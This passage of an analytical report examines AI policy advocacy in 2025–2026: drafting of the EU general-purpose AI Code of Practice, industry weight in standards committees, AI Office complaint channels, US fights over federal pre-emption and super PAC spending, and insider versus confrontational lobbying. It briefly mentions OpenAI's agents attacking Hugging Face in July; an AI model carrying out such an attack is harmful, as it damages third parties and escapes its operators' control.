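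The experts may have had their own reasons for this, although it looks like successful lobbying. The Act's rules on systemic risk concern dangers specific to the most capable models, but much weaker software can also discriminate. Under the third draft, a company had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

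The copyright chapter also became weaker. Earlier drafts required "due diligence" on datasets that a developer got from others, but the third draft required "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A developer could probably meet the new requirement by sending the supplier some questions, even if the answers were poor.

Civil society participants protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objects that the third draft of the code made voluntary any measures against violations of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to her, asking her to reject, if necessary, any code that failed to protect society from systemic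 risks, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

Reporters Without Borders walked out, but others stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let officials "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might lower the minimum requirements.

The final Code, published in July 2025, partly answered these complaints. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's architects, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that model providers had also won important concessions.

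Rights are still in a weaker position than the dangers that most concern AI safety groups. The Commission lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. But OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to satisfy the Code, has no risk tier for discrimination. Even so, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than any American state law.

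Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had said it would not sign without significant changes, and it still refused after the experts made several changes that companies wanted.

### Seats, votes and money in the standards committees

Standards are even harder for outsiders to influence. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them through a joint committee called JTC 21. If the Commission accepts a finished standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers.

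Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people on the committee, mostly through LinkedIn. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13 (9%) from civil society. The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200.

The European Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee, citing a 2025 questionnaire. The two findings may differ mainly because of how they count consultants. If only company employees count as industry, 89 of the 143 people in Corporate Europe Observatory's count, or 62%, came from outside it. Consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, although some work for technology companies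 and none has to declare publicly who is paying them.

Voting on standards matters more than taking part in the discussions. EU law gives four organisations, representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses, a right to take part, but they cannot vote. National standards bodies can, and industry is strong in those bodies too. Civil society supplied 4% of the members of the French AI committee and two of the 89 members of the British one, which still takes part despite Brexit. A multinational can join the committees of several countries at once. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

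The work also takes a lot of time. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation said that attending meetings and pulling together her side's comments was a full-time job. Another nonprofit expert waited nine months to get access to the documents. Experts also usually pay for their own travel.

On average, the EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000, the trade union confederation €366,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. These grants are for work on all European standards, of which AI is a small part. ECOS seems to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

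Groups that can spare the staff get some influence. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and the trade union confederation leads a task group on making the committee more inclusive. The children's rights group 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit are also active. An official estimated that in one national committee, about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. One well-prepared expert could have considerable influence in a group that small.

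A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, shows that objectors can beat much richer opponents by comparing a standard with the wording of the law. Large technology companies pushed for Europe to use the standard. Other experts objected that it dealt with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. One said that the definition of risk in the international standards would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The Commission also found the standard unsuitable, partly because it covered risks to an organisation and not to people's health, safety and rights. Not all the objectors came from advocacy groups, so it would be too much to call this a victory for civil society.

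The fight also delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some participants suspected that large companies welcomed the delay because they preferred to settle matters in international bodies, where they were stronger. Delay also works against rights groups, because people have less protection until the rules for high-risk systems take effect.

Better representation would not solve every problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that technical standards are unlikely to answer the Act's hardest legal and political questions. For example, how much bias to accept in a hiring system is a political choice, even if an engineer can specify how to measure that bias.

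Outsiders have trouble finding out who is making these choices. The committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, but the Commission replied that it did not hold them. The group then complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025.

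The Commission answered that disclosing working documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude AI companies and their expertise. Anjinho welcomed the detailed reply in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, but wrote that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

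### How outsiders can raise a concern

The Act created two advisory bodies that include people from outside government. One of them, the Scientific Panel, has 60 independent experts who help the AI Office and national authorities with enforcement. The panel can formally alert the office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Its members do not represent organisations, so an advocacy group with strong evidence would have to persuade them to act on it.

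The other body, the advisory forum, is meant to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, with places for industry, small companies, academia and civil society. It advises the Commission and the member states but cannot start an investigation or decide a case.

The AI Office has also opened three channels for reporting breaches, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes as tools to support enforcement. Anyone, including an advocacy group, can use the general complaint tool, but it covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot from the company that made its underlying model. It does not cover breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Those articles contain the main duties of model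 providers, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

A second channel does cover these duties, but only for businesses that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model. They must explain why they qualify, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. The third channel is for whistleblowers with a professional connection to a provider. They can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

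These limits leave watchdog groups with few ways to report a model provider. Suppose a European group noticed, as the Midas Project did in California, that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for a new model. The AI Office might well be interested, but the group couldn't use the general complaint tool because the allegation would concern a model provider's duties. It wouldn't qualify for the business channel either, and it could use the whistleblower channel only through an insider.

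The group could still write to the AI Office, brief a member of the Scientific Panel, ask a member of the European Parliament to raise the matter or go to the press. A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the office would monitor concerns raised by citizens, but an informal letter gives the group no clear right to an answer. The Ombudsman deals only with EU bodies, so she can't investigate OpenAI, but she can ask whether the Commission has done its job properly. After a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, she has already asked the Commission to clarify possible differences between the Act and the Code.

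A good tip may be valuable to the AI Office because it has few staff. In July 2026 it had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had requested 38 more staff for enforcement, but the request still needed approval in the 2027 budget.

### Who stayed, who protested and what they won

Among the rights groups, Article 19 stayed in the Code process and criticised it publicly, while Reporters Without Borders left. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, and Access Now, an international digital-rights group, both campaign on AI, but their part in the process is harder to trace.

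The AI safety groups mostly worked within the process. CeSIA's staff worked on the Code as part of the group's preferred approach of advising largely in private. The Future of Life Institute has built up expertise that others use. It runs the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, and its head of EU policy, Risto Uuk, edits a regular newsletter on the Act. But Uuk also told Corporate Europe Observatory, for its critical report, that the Commission's efforts to be friendly to business were mainly helping the largest technology companies.

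Days before the AI Office got its new powers, SaferAI, a French group that specialises in managing AI risks, joined other organisations in publishing a letter that urged the Commission to use those powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that they wanted to put this on record before the first decisions instead of criticising those decisions afterwards. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and suggested starting with cyber risks.

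A month later, the office sent its first requests for information to some of those companies and asked about security. This closely matches Touzet's advice, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave officials an obvious reason to ask the same questions.

Safety groups got more of what they wanted in the text of the Code. Under it, developers of the most advanced models must assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. They should also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, whereas California's legislators removed mandatory audits from SB 53. Rights groups lost the mandatory assessment of large-scale discrimination and later regained only part of what they had lost.

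Tone does not explain this difference well. Civil society groups wrote their open letter to complain about the third draft, so the letter can't have caused the concessions already in that draft. Rights groups had criticised the AI Act earlier, and some officials may have resented that. But the AI Office also kept safety groups out of the provider workshops, because it allocated access by type of organisation. Corporate Europe Observatory still got a meeting with Commission staff in January 2025, the same month it published its attack on the standards process. Meta was also harsh, calling the second draft "regulatory overreach".

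Technical resources are a better explanation. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with a blank page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as the starting point. Safety groups can offer detailed proposals on testing models, a subject that Bengio and some other experts knew well. Rights groups often had only one or two people to follow the whole process.

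Safety groups also had an easier request than rights groups did. Leading AI companies had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to manage severe risks, so a rule about cyberattacks or weapons formalised work they had said they would do. Checking a general-purpose model for discrimination across its many uses would have been a newer and more open-ended burden. Better technical staff might have helped rights groups define a workable test, but the companies would still have had a reason to resist it.

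The companies' strongest advantage, which no advocacy group had, was that a voluntary code would be of little use if the main developers refused to sign it, and everyone involved knew this. One civil society representative said that officials did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". When Reporters Without Borders walked out, the Code lost some legitimacy but could still work.

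Researchers could run a more precise test using the 354 written comments on the first draft. They could compare each organisation's proposed wording with the second draft, then check whether detailed proposals succeeded more often than general objections and whether hostile comments did worse than polite ones of similar quality.

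## How do groups defend rules that opponents try to undo?

Passing an AI law has rarely settled the dispute over it for long. President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law, and that July the EU amended its AI Act before many of the rules had taken effect.

### Why some reforms last

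The political scientist Eric Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* follows six American reforms after their enactment. They were meant to benefit the general public, often at the expense of well-organised interests, and most of them decayed. For example, Congress removed many special tax breaks in 1986, but by 2005 it had made more than 15,000 further changes to the tax code, many of which undid the reform, according to *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck's review of the book. Opponents can also leave a law on the books and pass new policies that defeat its purpose, which Patashnik calls "smothering", according to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008).

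Airline deregulation, by contrast, lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had protected airlines from competition. Some of the carriers that had gained most from the old rules went bankrupt, while new airlines started up and invested in routes that suited the new rules. Anyone who wanted to bring back the old system would have had few allies and would have faced opposition from the new airlines.

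In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said that durable reforms give people a stake in keeping them, encourage investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken or divide their opponents. He gave little weight to polls taken when a law passes, saying that organised groups matter more in the long run because they understand how a policy helps or hurts them, even when the details are hidden in regulations.

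Patashnik and Zelizer add in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that laws are safer if they pass by wide margins, deliver benefits quickly and have supporters who fix their faults. Laws that help everybody a little are at a disadvantage because nobody gains enough to organise. Such laws can still last if they change institutions or provide income for businesses that will then defend them.

In the Watson Institute's *Healthy change* (2016), Patashnik predicted that Congress would not repeal President Obama's Affordable Care Act outright but said the law was vulnerable to erosion. His forecast has held up fairly well. The law survived, but it lost several measures to control costs and its requirement that individuals buy insurance.

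He also cites research which found that federal programmes each had a 4% to 5% chance of being changed or ended in each of their first ten years. If that risk were constant, 34% to 40% of programmes would be changed or ended within a decade. State AI laws are not federal programmes, but they are also new. SB 53 took effect in 2026, New York's RAISE Act follows in 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

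SB 53 meets only some of Patashnik's conditions. It passed by wide margins, but its main benefit is a lower chance of a catastrophe, so people can't tell when it has protected them. It did not reduce its opponents' wealth. Many companies already published safety plans voluntarily, so they have made few investments that depend on the law and would lose little if it were repealed.

State officials have the clearest stake in the law, because it gave California's attorney general new powers that federal pre-emption would take away. Auditors may come to have a stake too. If Illinois's audits support a profession, its members will lobby to keep the audits, though they may also lobby for whichever kind pays best.

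### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Senators removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. By November, lawmakers were considering a similar ban in a military funding bill.

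This time 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the proposed ban on state AI laws, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Pushes Back on Potential State AI Law Ban* (2025). They came from both parties and from states as different as California and Louisiana. William Tong of Connecticut called the ban "a handout to Big Tech". The attorneys general wrote about scams against old people and chatbots that encouraged self-harm or had sexual conversations with children. Voters already recognised these dangers, whereas AI safety groups worry most about disasters that have not yet happened.

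Congress did not enact the ban, so the president acted alone. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) follows the response of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group. Its director, Alan Butler, argued within days of the order that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 to declare some of these laws pre-empted, EPIC filed formal comments arguing that the commission could not do so. No court had settled either argument by the end of November.

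The administration also put pressure on individual states. In February 2026 it told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill resembling SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then challenged a sitting state senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill. Illinois and Connecticut enacted laws covering frontier developers in 2026 despite the administration's warnings.

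Pre-emption became harder to oppose when its supporters offered something in return. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years but also required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California's legislators had cut audits from SB 53, so the federal draft was stronger on that point than the state law it threatened.

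The case for such a bargain is that one national rule would cover every developer and spare companies from following many different laws. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, says that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. That argument is weaker for frontier rules, which apply to a few very large companies. The main argument against the bargain is that Congress might not update its rules as the technology changed, and states could not fill the gaps. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a December debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

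Labour unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected the draft. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze on state laws, warning that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court.

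Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas that are the core of laws like SB 53: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. It exempted state laws protecting children, rules for businesses that use AI, and general consumer law. Those exemptions could have split the opposition by giving parents and consumer groups much of what they wanted, leaving the safety groups to oppose the bill alone.

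Encode had spent the previous year trying to hold such a coalition together. Its members included mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, religious and family-minded conservatives, Hollywood actors and Nashville singers worried about copies of their voices. Sneha Revanur said in May 2026 that no federal proposal had yet persuaded any important part of the coalition to leave. She also thought the other side was badly divided, with companies, trade associations and the White House disagreeing about how much regulation to accept. She made both remarks before the FRONTIER Act and its exceptions.

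In November Trahan announced a rewrite of the bill that would make federal law a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious frontier AI bills by 4 December, and none of them overrode stronger state laws. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

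Trahan's change of position is some of the best evidence that the defence worked, because she had co-written a three-year freeze in June. It is hard to say what persuaded her, because unions and state lawmakers had objected, AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and her party had just won an election in which AI was a major issue. Obernolte still had his reasons for wanting a national standard and had not signed on to the new version. President Trump could also veto whatever Congress passes.

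### Money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, the industry-backed network that wants light federal rules, entered the 2026 elections hoping to make politicians afraid of regulating AI. It works through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its opponent, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules and is backed by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

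The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). An analysis of federal filings by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which was 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

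Leading the Future won but lost funding. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, who had already given $25 million, cancelled a planned donation of the same amount. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The race also mobilised AI safety advocates, and Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

After the primaries, both networks largely avoided competitive races. The Intercept found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. An exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

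| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy it supports | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats and had no record on AI. The candidates it backed also did not always agree with its donors. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later came out in favour of state AI rules that the donors opposed.

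Public First helped elect two members of Congress who know from experience how opponents weaken a bill. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's original AI law. The group also backed Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act.

The overall election result mattered more than either network's record. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and took the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Public First can't take much credit for these results, because voters were angry about AI-enabled hacking and data centres that use a lot of electricity, and a president's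 party usually loses seats in midterms.

After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned people who want new AI laws that regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. An ordinary pre-emption bill also needs 60 votes, so advocacy groups that struggled to get a federal law through Congress now benefit from the same requirement.

Spending on elections also carries risks for the groups that rely on it. Patashnik says that laws passed by one party are more likely to be repealed when the other returns to power. Several of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost, and if strict AI rules become a Democratic cause, a Republican Congress may undo them.

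The other risk is depending on a company that the rules are meant to restrain. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could prevent stronger rules. Anthropic's money did not stop many safety advocates from openly criticising the draft, but a political committee may find it harder to criticise a company that is one of its main donors.

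### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take care that AI systems did not discriminate against people in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It did not address catastrophic risk. After legislators had postponed it once, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, without waiting for the courts. The new law relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Notice can help someone who suspects that a computer rejected them unfairly, but it does not make companies check for unfair decisions beforehand.

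The lawsuits only partly explain the end of the old act. Polis had doubts about it from the beginning and, when he signed it, asked legislators to improve it. The suits gave him and other critics another reason to give way, and the federal government got much of what it wanted without having to prove its case.

Patashnik's theory explains well why the act was so easy to replace. Because of the postponement, it had never taken effect, so companies had not built their systems around it and no applicant had used it to contest a decision. It had supporters, including EPIC, but few people or firms would lose something they already had if it was replaced. The postponement had also given opponents more time to organise.

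### Europe reopens the AI Act

The European Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, 15 months after it came into force. The amendment is known as the AI Omnibus. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready. Caroli (2026) writes in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that this situation was widely considered unworkable for industry.

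The standards committee's long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 was one reason the standards were missing, and their absence became the best argument for delaying the law. A group that wants to protect a law therefore benefits from getting it working on time, even if that means accepting a standard it considers only adequate.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), a Greek report. The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. It came into force on 27 July, six days before those rules were due to apply.

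Civil society groups failed to stop the amendment from letting companies use sensitive personal information, such as data on people's ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias in any AI system, subject to safeguards. The groups feared that companies would collect more of this information. Legislators replied that reducing bias was as legitimate an aim as protecting data. The two aims conflict because it is difficult to tell whether a system mistreats a minority without knowing who belongs to it.

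Other parts of the Act were weakened less than its critics had wanted. The Commission had proposed dropping companies' duty to teach their staff about AI, but the final text kept a weaker version of it. Parliament had wanted to remove toys, medical devices and other regulated products from the Act entirely, a demand that nearly made the negotiations fail. The final amendment removed overlapping requirements for machinery and gave makers of the other products more time to comply.

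Reopening the law even produced a new ban that the Commission had not proposed. The previous winter, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had generated millions of sexual deepfakes. Parliament and the member states responded by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

The rules that matter most to AI safety groups survived intact. Duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the AI Office gained powers to inspect companies and impose recurring penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The safety groups can't claim this as their own victory, because the Commission itself had proposed a larger role for the office. The conditions in Patashnik's theory explain the outcome better. The duties for general-purpose models had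 applied since August 2025, leading companies had signed a code to comply with them, and an office with its own staff had reason to defend them, whereas the rules for high-risk systems had none of these advantages.

Industry complained that the EU was deregulating too slowly, while digital-rights groups complained that it had gone too far, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Companies that share her view will probably ask for more changes before the new deadlines arrive.

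### Does defending a law take confrontation?

The American defence was more confrontational than the campaign that won SB 53. In 2025 the bill's sponsors relied on an expert report and negotiation. A year later, groups denied the federal government's legal authority and spent millions of dollars to defeat or elect particular politicians, while attorneys general publicly accused Congress of serving large technology companies. Street protest seems to have played little part.

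Confrontation suited the defenders because they mostly needed to block proposals. A senator can fear voting for an unpopular ban without trusting a group's technical advice. Cooperation mattered too, because someone had to persuade Trahan to write a floor into her bill, and Encode's coalition depended on trust between people who disagree about almost everything else.

Colorado and Europe provide weaker evidence that defenders need to confront their opponents. Their rules were vulnerable mainly because they had not yet taken effect, and a more confrontational campaign might not have changed that. The lawsuits in Colorado do show that opponents will confront a law after it passes, whether or not its supporters are confrontational too.

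In the United States, a permanent switch to cooperation after enactment would have been badly timed, because advocacy groups still needed their coalitions in November 2025. Within ten months of SB 53's signing, its defenders faced six federal attempts to override state AI laws, including a plan that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026.

Not every group has to keep fighting. American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, so separate political committees already do that. A technical group can advise California's officials while Public First opposes their critics in elections. But the adviser then depends on other people to keep its law in force, and in 2026 those people relied heavily on money from Anthropic.

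## Does a confrontational record cost a group its access to officials?

Advocacy groups don't generally seem to lose access to officials by campaigning publicly. In surveys of European interest groups, those that campaign in public also tend to lobby officials directly. But the surveys covered media work and mobilising members, which are much milder than calling an official a coward or publishing a private email. Knowledge of the harsher tactics comes mostly from campaigners' own experience.

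### Why officials agree to meetings

Officials get more requests for meetings than they can accept, so they favour people who bring something useful, such as an advocacy group that knows that a definition in a draft rule won't work. Eising (2007) treats access to EU policymakers partly as an exchange of this kind, in which officials and business groups depend on each other's resources, and examines it with a survey of 800 business associations.

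The exchange also requires discretion. An official who shows a group an unfinished draft takes a risk, because a leak could anger a minister or a company. The group has a reason to keep quiet, because the two sides will probably meet again and it could lose a year of early drafts over one headline. Officials also talk to each other, so if a group embarrasses one, others may stop replying to it. If access works like this, a confrontational group starts at a disadvantage, because officials can't be sure what it will do with the next draft.

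But officials also meet people they would rather avoid. Ignoring a group that can get a story into the newspapers, go to court or turn voters against a minister is dangerous, and a meeting is an easy way to find out what the group plans to do next. Such a group gets its meeting because it has a reputation for making trouble, and it might lose the meeting if it promised to stop. Meta had this kind of power over the EU's Code of Practice because the code needed the main developers' signatures.

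Officials probably give groups they fear a different kind of access from groups they trust. An official may meet a feared group for an hour and tell it nothing, then send the draft rule to a trusted group that has never been in the news. Counting meetings would miss this difference. Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994), in *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, distinguish consultation from bargaining and negotiation in British policymaking, and find that relatively few groups had a privileged status. They also warn against confusing a group's strategy with its status. A group can choose to write polite private memos, but officials decide whether to treat it as an insider.

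### CeSIA's case for quiet work

A co-founder of CeSIA, the French expert group, published a detailed argument for the insider strategy in 2026. He began as a more outspoken campaigner and at first found private policy work strange and slightly distasteful. About 70% of CeSIA's work is now invisible to outsiders.

He describes three ways to behave in a meeting. A campaigner using the "bazooka" delivers prepared talking points regardless of what the official needs, as if there will never be another chance. The "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The assistant might write a short note, introduce an expert, or point out that another official document already contains the wording the official wants, which makes it politically safe to use. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a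 question closer to the group's real concern. By then the assistant has become a "trusted advisor", and the official is more likely to listen to a warning.

CeSIA used this approach on the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme begun in the G7 in which AI companies publicly answer a set of questions. Its co-founder says CeSIA made sure the questions covered whistleblower protection and the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. The gain is modest, but readers can check it against the questionnaire.

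His argument depends on how many people make the decision. A campaigner who offends one of the 650 members of the House of Commons loses about 0.15% of the audience. In the French executive, he says, perhaps three or four people matter on AI. Offending one of four loses 25% of the audience and could lose the rest, because they all know each other. He therefore thinks confrontation is acceptable in a parliament, where a campaigner has many chances, but reckless in a ministry. He would rather brief two or three well-placed advisers than try to convert the whole French parliament.

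This reasoning suggests that confrontation hurts a group more after a law is enacted, because the executive branch does most of the implementation and enforcement. Over a hundred California legislators voted on SB 53, but only the attorney general can sue for its penalties. Yet the attorney general is an elected politician who may want to look tough on AI companies, so his office may still welcome a confrontational group with a public following.

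The co-founder admits that he often can't tell what CeSIA's work changed. He partly agrees with a colleague who suggested that outside pressure had made the insiders' successes possible, and says that coverage of AI risk in the English-language press often helped them gain access. He also concedes that access to the executive can disappear after an election, while legislation and public opinion tend to last longer, and that an adviser who never gets round to explaining the real danger becomes a flatterer. If the US government refuses to cooperate until 2028, he says, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait.

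He has also withdrawn a claim in an early draft of his argument that ordinary people had no power over AI policy. One reason was that child safety dominates the AI agenda in several countries, mainly because of public concern. CeSIA itself tells political advisers that "red lines" for AI are safe to support, citing a poll in which French people favoured them by nine to one. Even quiet lobbying can therefore depend on public opinion that others may have worked to create.

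One critic who works in the same French circles warned that if only a few officials matter, a clumsy group could make them unwilling to listen to anyone on AI safety. Discretion makes this problem worse because hardly anybody sees a bad private memo, whereas a public campaign that goes wrong draws criticism that the campaigners can learn from. Other groups might never find out why officials didn't answer their emails.

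### ControlAI's blunter approach

Alfour (2026), who originated ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, had already argued for nearly the opposite approach. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, he says that groups should simply tell lawmakers about the risk of extinction, and considers persuasion "literally the easiest step". He thinks safety groups have spent a decade inventing clever reasons, in the name of professionalism, to avoid saying openly what they believe.

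Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and so had staffers and MPs who saw its draft statement, García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The group kept the word "extinction" anyway. It had no contacts in Parliament when it started in 2024, and found the first ten supporters the hardest to win. Once it had 40 or 50, they began to introduce colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. Of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 were with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff alone.

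The group's access also extended beyond backbenchers. García Martínez has briefed the prime minister's office, and ControlAI staff have testified at hearings in the Canadian Parliament. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, July 2026) describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, as leading the effort in Westminster through ControlAI.

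In the discussion of Alfour's article, some readers were unimpressed by the 112 signatures it reported. One counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the signatories, and found that 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion about the harms of chatbots that same month. The reader looked up five of the 35 and found that just one had spoken about the dangers of superintelligence. Alfour answered that the article was about whether politicians would listen to warnings of extinction, and wasn't a report on ControlAI's impact. The signatures are good evidence that politicians will listen to such warnings, but much weaker evidence for Alfour's other suggestion, that the approach is more effective than quieter work.

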